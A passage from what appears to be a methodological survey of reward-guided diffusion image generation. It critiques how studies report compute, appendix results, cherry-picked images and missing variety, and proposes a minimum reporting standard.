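|---|---|---|---|
| FreeDoM | 100 | 100 | 4.5 |
| DSG | 100 | 100 | 4.5 |
| DiffRGD | 400 | 300 | 16.5 |
| ADMMDiff | 1,100 | 1,000 | 46.4 |

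In the time DiffRGD takes to generate one face, a user could generate three with DSG and keep the best, or run DSG with more steps, but the study tests neither option.

Counting network evaluations doesn't always show how much compute a remedy uses. The survey criticises LGD for using 20 random samples per step, but these are noisy copies of one clean-image estimate, so they multiply the calls to the reward and not to the denoiser. This adds little time if the reward network is small. In the bird benchmark, one pass through JiT-H takes about 50% more arithmetic than one through DiT, but DiT also has to decode its compressed image at every guided step. Time per image on the same hardware accounts for these differences.

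### Results in the appendix and selected pictures

A paper can report its results accurately and still give most readers the wrong impression if the unfavourable numbers appear only in an appendix, as the average rewards do in the MIRA study.

Lee and Lee's restoration tests have a similar problem. The main text reports that the clean-image models had the best LPIPS on deblurring and super-resolution. The appendix adds that no model beat a trivial baseline on pixel accuracy, measured by PSNR. For deblurring, returning the blurred photograph unchanged scored 21.78, while the best guided result was 21.56. For super-resolution, bicubic enlargement scored 23.66 and the best model 23.56. LPIPS is a sensible measure of blur, but readers should know that Lee and Lee chose it because the PSNR results were disappointing.

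Pictures leave even more room for selection. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 paintings for their style test, but they present only example images as evidence for style guidance and for combining text with a style or a segmentation map. They also tried a version of DPS that projects each ordinary step onto the sphere, which directly tests whether the shell constraint itself helps. They report that it allowed steps 100 times as large without artefacts, but the evidence is again pictures, so a reader can't tell how often it failed.

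Lee and Lee handled this better in the bird benchmark, showing 15 randomly drawn pictures for each species and guidance setting, although they picked the five species to look very different from each other. The safest approach is to fix the prompts and random seeds before running the remedy and to show every resulting picture alongside baseline pictures at the same reward.

### Missing variety

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that DSG loses variety but don't measure the loss, and neither their restoration scores nor their FIDs would show it. PSNR and LPIPS compare each restored image with one original, so a method that always returned the same good restoration for a given input would score well.

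Measuring variety takes little extra work. An experimenter can generate, say, ten images from each of 100 sketches and calculate the average LPIPS between images made from the same sketch. The average should be reported with a realism score, because distorted images can also differ widely from each other. With larger sets, recall or coverage can measure how much of the reference distribution the method still reaches. Jia and colleagues report that recall rises from 0.49 to 0.54 with Auto-MOG on Stable Diffusion XL.

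### A minimum reporting standard

*DiffRGD* tests manifold projection and shell constraints under one protocol, but not robust rewards or reward ensembles. Adding those two to its restoration tests would make little sense, because the loss there is a simple pixel comparison with no network to retrain. Testing all four remedies requires a learned reward, such as a human-preference model, and one frozen base model that all the methods steer.

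Whether a paper tests one remedy or four, it should report at least the following:

- **Strength:** results at five or more guidance strengths for each remedy and for guidance without it, continuing until realism clearly deteriorates.
- **Matched reward:** realism and held-out reward at two or more equal values of the steering reward, all in the same table.
- **Graders:** at least one scorer that measures the same quality as the steering reward but has a different architecture and training data.
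- **Images:** the number of images, the reference set and the image processing, with scores for unguided images and an equally large set of real photographs.
- **Variety:** recall, coverage or the average difference between several images made from the same prompt.
- **Computation:** time per image, and a baseline that spends the same time on extra steps or on choosing the best of several images.
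- **Tuning:** how many settings the researchers tried for each method, and which prompts they used to choose between them.
- **Pictures:** examples from prompts and seeds that the researchers fixed in advance, including the failures.
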